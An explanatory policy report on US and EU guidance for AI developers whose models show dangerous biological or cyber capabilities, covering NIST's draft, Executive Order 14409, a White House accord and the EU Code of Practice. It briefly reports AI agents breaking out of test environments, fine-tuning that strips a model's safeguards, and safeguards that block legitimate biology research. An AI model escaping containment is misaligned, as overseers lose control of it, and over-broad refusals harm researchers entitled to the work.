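# Government guidelines on when and how developers should modify, withhold or restrict AI models with dangerous capabilities

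## What happens after a test finds a dangerous capability?

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could substantially help someone cause large-scale harm. The main example in biology is helping to design a more dangerous virus, and in cybersecurity it is breaking into well-defended computer networks. The largest AI companies now routinely run these tests before a release. There is much less agreement on whether a developer should change the model, withhold it or restrict who can use it when a test finds a dangerous capability. Researchers and policy groups in several countries have asked governments for guidelines on that decision.

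A model built for vaccine makers shows why it is hard to decide whether to restrict a model. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev et al., 2023) describes EVEscape, which forecasts the mutations that would let a virus evade antibodies from vaccination or earlier infection. To test it, the researchers trained it only on virus sequences available before 2020 and compared its forecasts with the mutations that later appeared in the coronavirus. By May 2023, half of its top predictions for the most closely studied part of the spike protein had appeared in the pandemic. The figure for the best laboratory experiments was 46%, and those experiments could not start until the pandemic was well under way because they needed antibodies from infected or vaccinated people.

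A forecast of how a virus will evolve can help a vaccine maker prepare for strains that do not exist yet, but it could also help someone make a virus that current vaccines fail to stop. Research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual use, and a single result can qualify. *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution* (Youssef, Gurev and colleagues, 2025) describes 83 designed spike proteins that resisted antibodies about as well as variants that emerged up to a year later. They were designed so that developers could test vaccines against future versions of the virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research, cites this study as evidence that models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones. That claim goes further than the study, which produced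 synthetic proteins for testing vaccines, but the inference is understandable. Cybersecurity has the same problem, because attackers can use the same methods as defenders to find software flaws.

### Biological and general-purpose models

EVEscape is a biological AI model, which means its developers trained it mainly on biological data to make predictions about biology. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT learns from broad data and performs many kinds of task. Guidance written for one kind of model tends to fit the other badly, including in how it defines who would have to follow it.

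*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Universities made the vast majority, although companies are more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classes as notable. Judging by the count's percentages, only about 22 are frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems, a field dominated by well-funded companies. Most biological models are small, and even the largest training runs in biology use roughly a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier run. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) therefore argues that controls that rely on frontier AI's need for enormous computing infrastructure, such as export restrictions on hardware, often miss biological tools altogether, which developers in 76 countries build.

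General-purpose and biological models also pose different kinds of risk. A general-purpose model can explain, plan and troubleshoot, so the main worry is that it enables more people to do dangerous work. The evidence for this is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. It also reviews a randomised trial of 153 participants in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. A biological model can predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new protein, which presumably is most useful to people who already know how to use the results.

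General-purpose models and specialised biological tools are becoming harder to separate. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites evaluations in which AI agents (general-purpose models that carry out tasks with software tools) could already choose and operate several biological tools. Such agents may also help users rebuild functions that a tool's developer had filtered out. If a university laboratory released a narrow tool that only specialists can run, a company's agent could then run it for people without that expertise.

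### Weights, access and testing

A developer's options after a test finds a dangerous capability depend on who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. If the developer publishes them, which makes the model "open-weight", anyone can download a copy, and downloaded copies can't be recalled.

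The alternative is access through an application programming interface (API). The weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also reverse the decision to offer the model this way, as long as nobody has stolen or published the weights.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and about one in five models in Epoch AI's count were made this way. It can also undo a developer's precautions. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened to Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from its training data. They then published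 the model's weights, as academics normally do. Within weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned Evo on viruses that infect humans, though these belonged to a benign family.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In some evaluations, the model answers a set of questions and its score is compared with experts' scores. In others, called uplift studies, people attempt a task with and without the model. Evaluators in biology usually test the model on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and infer from the results whether it could do the dangerous one, because testing that directly could itself be hazardous or could breach national law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

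### Three responses

A developer that finds a dangerous capability can modify the model by removing hazardous data before training, training the model to refuse certain requests, or adding filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It can also withhold the model, or publish a description of it without releasing the weights. A third option is to restrict access to users who meet stated criteria, perhaps in tiers with stricter checks for riskier functions. For example, Google DeepMind restricted AlphaProteo, its protein-design model, to selected researchers.

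Filtering works only if the developer withholds the weights, because a filter on the developer's server has no effect on a copy of the model running on someone else's computer. Epoch AI found that, among frontier language models with safeguards, 95% filter requests or answers during use and 62% restrict access. Only 6% of biology-specific models with safeguards filter during use. Their developers more often train the finished model to avoid hazardous output (65%) or remove dangerous sequences from the training data (35%). These measures can remain in place after the weights are released, though Evo's history suggests that the protection they give is limited.

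Test results are hard to interpret, which is one reason not to attach a single fixed response to each. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse, for reasons recorded by Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's capability threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI described its own step as precautionary, and Google DeepMind acted on an early-warning alert. The test results alone would not have settled what to do, but each company had a written policy that linked such results to a next step.

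Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that Anthropic was largely justified in taking its precautions, even though the published tests gave no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It argues that the tests reveal only a limited amount, but that what they do reveal makes the risk plausible. Scores have kept rising since then, and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reports on its 2026 dashboard of biology benchmarks that frontier models have surpassed the human-expert baselines. Once all the leading models beat the experts, a high score no longer helps anyone decide how to treat each one.

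Better tests would fix some of this, but not the problem that EVEscape raises, where a high score measures both a model's value to a vaccine maker and its danger. Nor would they supply facts that lie outside the model. For example, two models could have identical scores for predicting immune escape. One might be a university model whose weights have been online for a year, alongside several free equivalents, while the other is kept on a company's servers and has no public rival. Withholding the next version of the university model would achieve little, because its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it, is small. Withholding the company's model might achieve a lot, but it might also deprive vaccine researchers of the only tool of its kind, and no capability test measures that loss. Interviews in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring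 2026* (2026) suggest that such losses are real, because model safeguards often restrict well-intentioned work in computational biology.

### Calls for government guidance

Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Science* in August 2024 that developers should not have to decide alone how to respond to dangerous capabilities. Some developers of biological models had already pledged to evaluate their models before release and to limit access where a system presents "meaningful and unresolved risks". Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the pledge but thought it insufficient, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, seldom have biosecurity expertise and have no standard way to evaluate risk. They wanted mandatory testing for a narrow class of advanced biological models, with a federal agency able to impose safety measures. Officials would review the results and decide, "with a presumption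 toward openness", whether to limit access or require developers to offer the model only through an API. Bloomfield and colleagues left it to those officials to decide which results should lead to which restriction.

Three of the same authors co-wrote *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* that November. The paper opens with researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory testing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could assist with standard laboratory tasks. It describes this work as one of only a handful of such efforts and urges governments to determine what adequate testing and mitigation should involve. Mitigation here means any measure that lowers the risk from a model, whether by changing the model or limiting its use.

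Both articles came largely from one American centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so they are not fully independent sources. Wider support came a year later, in December 2025, when INHR, a non-profit organisation with a Geneva branch, published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. The recommendations grew out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts that INHR hosts with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They cover biological and general-purpose models, but only harms that could have a global impact.

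In the sixth of its twenty recommendations, INHR asks governments to require regular safety evaluations for the most serious risks and to consider what consequences and remedies should follow when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability (its term is "capabilities of concern"). It also asks them to develop and share guidelines so that developers, deployers and others can "recognize when and how to mitigate the risks". In Recommendation 10, on open release, it asks governments to analyse the benefits and vulnerabilities of different ways of releasing a model, and to consider when it might be appropriate to limit access to weights, source code, training data and documentation.

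The list of endorsers is unusual for a document on this subject. It includes Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two Chinese AI policy organisations, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India, and groups from Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of them is a government, and the working group's members took part as individuals. Still, agreement across those countries that developers need such guidelines has some value, even though INHR did not try to write them. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that developers and policymakers had still not established clear, consistently applied boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risk.

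### How many biological models have safeguards

Without such guidance, most developers of biological models have put no documented safeguard in place. Bengio and colleagues give the commonly quoted figure that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard. The figure comes from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which reports safeguards for "fewer than 3%" of the "360+" models in an Epoch AI database, or about ten models. The slightly larger total in Bengio and colleagues' safety report presumably reflects a different version of the same database. Villalobos and Atanasov add that the most capable models, such as the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tend to have more safeguards, though others tend to leave this out when they repeat the number.

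Epoch AI later found safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 models, almost the same share as in the earlier count, but it included general-purpose models. About 21 of the 22 frontier language models (95%) have safeguards, compared with about 17 of the more than 1,170 other models (1.4%). Formal risk assessments before release are rarer still, at 2.5% of all models. These figures cover only what developers wrote down, which a language model mostly extracted from papers, and Epoch AI did not judge whether any of the safeguards work. The low percentages are also less alarming if most of the models could do little harm, as Bloomfield and colleagues assume when they propose overseeing only a few.

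So it matters more how developers handle the dangerous tools. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Both numbers come from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Webster and colleagues produced in 2025 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. They found about 1,100 tools, selected 57 at the frontier of eight categories, from protein engineering to vaccine design, and scored each one. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools rated "Red", for high concern, and 15 rated "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, the same kind of function that makes EVEscape useful to vaccine makers.

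The 23% is 13 of 57 tools, and the 61.5% is eight of those 13. With numbers this small, judging two or three tools differently would shift the percentages considerably. The rating reflects both availability and capability, so a tool's openness helps put it on the Red list, which partly explains the 61.5%. Another result from the index avoids this problem by comparing capability and availability separately. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was, so the more dangerous of these 57 tools were no harder to get than the rest.

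## What has the US federal government told developers to do?

The US government had drafted the kind of guidance INHR wanted almost a year before INHR asked for it. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Since then the White House has issued an action plan, an executive order and a testing framework that it has kept secret, and has reached an accord with six AI companies. For the most part, these documents don't explain what a developer should do after a worrying test result.

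### NIST's draft guidance

The draft deals with the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. It sets seven objectives for the developer: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how it does all this. The draft suggests voluntary practices for each objective, and the institute expects developers to meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate".

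Under the guidance, developers can begin with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are worrying or unclear, they can move to slower, more precise tests. A developer that still finds a danger should add safeguards and have a red team (testers who act as attackers) try to get around them. It should then estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If it can't manage that risk adequately, Practice 5.3 advises it to "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed".

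That is the draft's most direct answer to the question, and it leaves the decision with the developer. The draft recommends that the developer ask whether more safeguards are feasible, whether more time would produce a better estimate of the risk, and whether a more limited deployment would be wiser. It also suggests that the developer consider leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release, and a larger one where the possible harm is severe or the evidence is weak. But whether a risk counts as adequately managed depends on each organisation's own risk tolerance, so two companies that got identical results and followed the advice could reach different decisions about whether to release their models.

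The draft is firmer in two places. It says that a developer relying on keeping a model confidential should build the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises. The institute also suggests that developers write down in advance the concrete steps they will take if measurements show that their mitigations are inadequate. The government would have no part in choosing those steps.

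The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests releasing a model in stages, such as by offering it through an API before publishing its weights. It also suggests starting with a small audience, such as cybersecurity professionals who can fix bugs, and widening access gradually. Developers can limit the riskiest features to users who are less likely to misuse them. The last example mitigation is headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but under that heading the institute says only that significant changes to the development plan may be appropriate, including a delay if necessary.

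There is much less advice on benefits. Developers should consider the costs and benefits of their planned mitigations, quantifying them where possible, and may revise their plans when something changes their tolerance for risk, "such as increases in expected benefits". A company could presumably use this to justify accepting more risk from a model that speeds up vaccine design. The practice doesn't explain how to weigh a faster vaccine against a small chance of a pandemic, or how a company should count benefits and harms to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

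An appendix applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse. It suggests ranking scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how large the model's marginal risk is, and how likely the model is to help someone past the existing barriers. Those barriers can be technical, such as a lack of laboratory skill; operational, such as a lack of equipment; or motivational, such as the belief that the project is too difficult to attempt. A model that removes only the technical barrier may do limited harm. The appendix also describes a shortcut for developers that can't afford laboratory studies. If such a study has already found that one model gives people worrying help, and a new model scores much lower than that one on related questions, the new model's developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. The example doesn't cover a new model that scores just as high, so its developer would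 need to return to Practice 5.3.

### What the Johns Hopkins comments criticised

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was behind much of the 2024 campaign for mandatory testing, commented on the first draft of July 2024. Its comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, praises most of the draft but objects that NIST wrote it with general-purpose models in mind.

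The centre objected partly to the scope of NIST's guidance, which applies to "dual-use foundation models". These must have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), be trained on broad data and work in a wide range of contexts. The centre argued that some biological models had grown large enough to qualify. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on data from 2.78 billion proteins. The centre asked NIST to state explicitly that the guidance covered such models and to give them their own section.

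It also argued that testing works differently in biology. Red teams usually check whether a chatbot will pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, but testing a biological model might produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before, and confirming the result might require risky laboratory work. The centre therefore recommended testing with harmless stand-ins, stronger cybersecurity for the tests and a policy on which details to publish. It added that an output may be of little concern until someone feeds it into a second model, so developers should consider combinations of tools as well as their own model. Finally, it wanted NIST either to cover accidents or to say clearly that the guidance covered only deliberate misuse.

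The second draft partly addresses these points. Its biology appendix recommends harmless stand-ins and suggests that organisations consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. But a footnote on scope excludes accidental harm and the risks from smaller, specialised models. The appendix acknowledges that protein-design models are an important potential source of risk but does not cover them, because evaluating them typically requires other methods.

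This leaves most developers of biological models without guidance, and the proposal from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would have helped only a few of them. It would not have covered EVEscape, which forecasts how viruses escape immunity, because the centre classed it as a "narrow" model that needs a separate form of governance.

### What became of the draft

NIST appears neither to have finalised the guidance nor to have formally withdrawn it. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST, and the agency took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation lists the status since that date as "processing consultation", in the entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024),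 in an update from March 2026, calls the guidance an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

Politics probably explains the delay. The consultation on the second draft opened on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office and rescinded Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden had told NIST to write guidelines for developers. NIST also had authority for the draft under an act of Congress, so it could still have finished it. The government chose other priorities, and in June 2025 it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

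### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The White House set out those priorities in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. Its section on biosecurity is mainly about synthetic DNA. It proposes requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and having suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The section also gives CAISI the job of building and updating evaluations of national-security risks, together with security agencies and research institutions. Elsewhere the plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for such risks, in partnership with their developers and agencies that have expertise in biological, chemical and other weapons.

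Screening DNA orders is useful partly because it works the same way whether a dangerous design came from a company's model, a university's model or no model at all. But CAISI's tasks are for the government to carry out. They could give developers better tests, but they don't specify what developers should do with the results. The plan also encourages developers to release open-weight models, but doesn't specify which findings should stop a release.

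CAISI's testing has limits too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. In June 2026 the administration reportedly put limits on CAISI. The executive order that Trump signed that month does not mention CAISI and lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as one of the bodies to consult.

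### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026 in response to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the order is about defending government and private computer systems. Section 3 covers the release of new models and gave agencies 60 days to set up the process.

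The process begins with measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to develop classified benchmarks for this, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model scored.

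The next steps depend on the developer's cooperation. It can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides work together to choose. The 30-day limit applies to the period before that release, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no date for public release.

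The partners are included to strengthen cyber defence. The order's stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and an earlier section calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Early access would let some of the people who can fix software flaws use a model that is good at finding them before most potential attackers could.

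In one respect the order is more useful to a developer than NIST's draft, because it links a particular finding to a particular sequence of releases. A company that learns its model is covered knows that the government would like it to release the model to a small group first. But the order doesn't say what should happen if something alarming turns up during the 30 days. It sets no conditions for moving from trusted partners to the public, doesn't mention safeguards in the model itself, and never suggests that a developer might have to withhold a model. Because the threshold is classified, a developer also can't work out for itself whether the process applies.

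The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary process might miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

The threshold covers only cyber capability, and the order does not mention biology. A general-purpose model that gave novices serious help with a biological weapon would not be covered if it was mediocre at hacking. A specialised biological model such as EVEscape has no hacking ability, so it could not be covered. By contrast, the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's order gave help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as its first example of a serious risk, and cyberattacks as its second.

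Adding a biological threshold to section 3 would not be enough to fix this. A few weeks' head start helps in cybersecurity because a software company can often patch a flaw in that time. Vaccine developers would need much longer to prepare for a new pathogen, so giving defenders early access would do less to reduce biological danger.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was 1 August 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft,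 according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article adds that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open models. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, presidential advisers had told companies that the government would not, for now, ask for these tests on open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that such models increase competition and help defenders. The exemption is still hard to defend as a safety measure, because a developer can't recall published weights. That makes a test before release more valuable for an open-weight model than for one on a company's servers.

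The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration has reportedly asked companies to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does, which would at least delay a second assessment from outside the country.

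The framework may tell participating companies exactly what to do after a bad result, but those instructions are no use to a university, a start-up or anyone else who hasn't seen them. There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmarks, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities the government worries about most and let developers train their models to the test. It's less clear why the procedure also has to be secret. A document could explain how long a restricted release should last, and what a developer has to show before ending it, without revealing any test questions.

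### Is it licensing in practice?

The final clause of Section 3 specifies that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Conner still calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the events of June 2026 give that description some support.

According to 高, in the middle of the month the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it mentions only one model. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner's access individually.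 Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the scheme is voluntary in name, but that a company can't realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national-security risk.

None of this contradicts the clause, which limits only what section 3 authorises. The government can still use its powers under other laws, including export controls, and a company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review presumably takes that into account. "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description for the few companies with closed models near the cyber threshold. It doesn't fit other developers, because the framework exempts those with open-weight models and doesn't cover those with biological models.

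The June interventions are also the clearest case of the federal government telling developers what to do about a dangerous capability. The government required Anthropic to withdraw its models and OpenAI to restrict its models. But each instruction applied to one company, and other developers could learn little from it. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and questioning the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to replace changing, ad hoc instructions with public federal rules.

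### The September accord

Biology returned to federal policy on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor should assess it. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports.

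Both the internal team and the board committee are supposed to make sure that the company remedies any problems found. This instruction covers what to do after a bad result, and it applies to biology, which Executive Order 14409 does not cover. But the accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not define a problem or a remedy. A company could respond to the same finding by adding a filter, limiting access or cancelling a release, and in each case report that it had remedied the problem. The accord also applies only to its six signatories, while universities make most biological models.

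The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and the White House's description of the controls, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, puts the emphasis on models that access computer systems in unexpected ways. That emphasis is understandable after a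 year in which AI agents broke out of several test environments, but it suggests that the first standards may include little about biology.

### Why the administration wants a voluntary scheme

The administration's main reason is economic and strategic. The White House credits America's lead in AI to its industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden that industry with regulation, and it wants the best and most secure technology deployed quickly against threats to the country. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, when the accord was announced, the vice president made a similar case for working with companies instead of regulating them.

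Trump gave reporters two further reasons, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He said that the models are so complex that outsiders have great difficulty examining them, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord morally binding, though Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

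The argument from complexity is hard to reconcile with the administration's own policies, since the accord relies on outside auditors and the executive order has the NSA test models. Relying on prosecution makes more sense for cybercrime than for an engineered pandemic. A typical cyberattack does limited damage and the threat of prison may deter the next one, but an arrest after a pandemic had started would come far too late. The economic argument is stronger, but it mainly counts against compulsory rules. The government could publish voluntary guidelines on how to respond to test results without requiring anyone to obtain a licence, and NIST was doing roughly that in January 2025.

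Congress has not passed a law to fill the gap, and Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, and that consensus on new ones was "elusive".

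## What do the European Union, US states and other governments require?

In the European Union, a developer that follows the official code for the most advanced general-purpose models may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This rule is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. None of the published US federal documents sets a rule as strict. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

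The chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety or society as a whole. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises these models.

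### From a test result to a decision

Companies that sign must consider four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first risk includes accidents, which NIST's draft excluded, as well as attacks. It also covers help for both experts and novices, because it includes increasing the harm an attack could do and "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

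For each of the four, the company defines a series of risk tiers. Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable, to depend on what the model can do, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The company's written framework describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

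Suppose a company's second tier of biological risk covers models that give novices substantial help, and its framework requires filters and account monitoring for these models. During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as after a set amount of computation. If the results suggest that the model is close to the second tier, the company carries out a fuller assessment, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and applies its criteria. It must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards.

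If the company finds the risk unacceptable, or foresees that it soon will be, Measure 4.2 of the code requires it to keep the model off the market, restrict its release, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The company must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may proceed only once the risk is acceptable. The measure covers development and use as well as release, so in principle a company might have to stop training a model or stop its own staff from using it.

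The company chooses among these responses. Its options for reducing the risk are much the same as in NIST's draft and include limiting API access to vetted users. But the code adds that safeguards must withstand attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, which is hard to achieve for open-weight models. The company must also consider how it plans to distribute the model. The code doesn't ban releasing weights, but a developer would struggle to show that a model in a high biological tier was safe to publish.

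The company then sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report must state what conditions would make the justification invalid, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version. Officials may see the company's reasoning only after people have started using the model, so this is not an approval process.

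The code sets fewer requirements for models that pose little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of existing models. If a new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one the company has already assessed, and nothing else suggests extra risk, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it or publish a summary of its report. A company also doesn't have to protect a model from theft if an open-weight model is already more capable.

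The code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with identical test results could make different decisions, as they could under NIST's draft. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, considers it critical that companies set their criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. The code only partly prevents this, because a company can update its framework as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. Under commercial pressure, a company could raise a threshold shortly before a launch, though it would have to justify the change to the AI Office in writing.

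Health benefits have almost no place in the EU Code of Practice's rules on whether to release a model. Commitment 4, which governs that decision, is based on the probability and severity of harm and does not mention benefits, while NIST's draft at least lets a company revise its plans when expected benefits increase. The code addresses health benefits only in a recital, one of its introductory clauses, which encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This is a good reason to prefer a precise filter to a blunt one, but it doesn't help a company whose precise filters have failed decide whether to release a model useful to vaccine researchers.

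### Who signed, and what the others owe

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

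A company that doesn't sign the GPAI Code of Practice still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure its models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the company can demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means", which leaves it to work out what would satisfy the regulator. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* says the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They don't get immunity, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

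The safety duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk, whereas the Trump administration has reportedly exempted open-weight models from the voluntary US tests.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can evaluate a model. The Commission can demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, even beyond what the developer's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and make the developer switch off any logging that would track them. These powers would presumably let evaluators test a model without its safeguards and without revealing their questions to the company. That secrecy is useful in biology, where a good test question can itself be sensitive.

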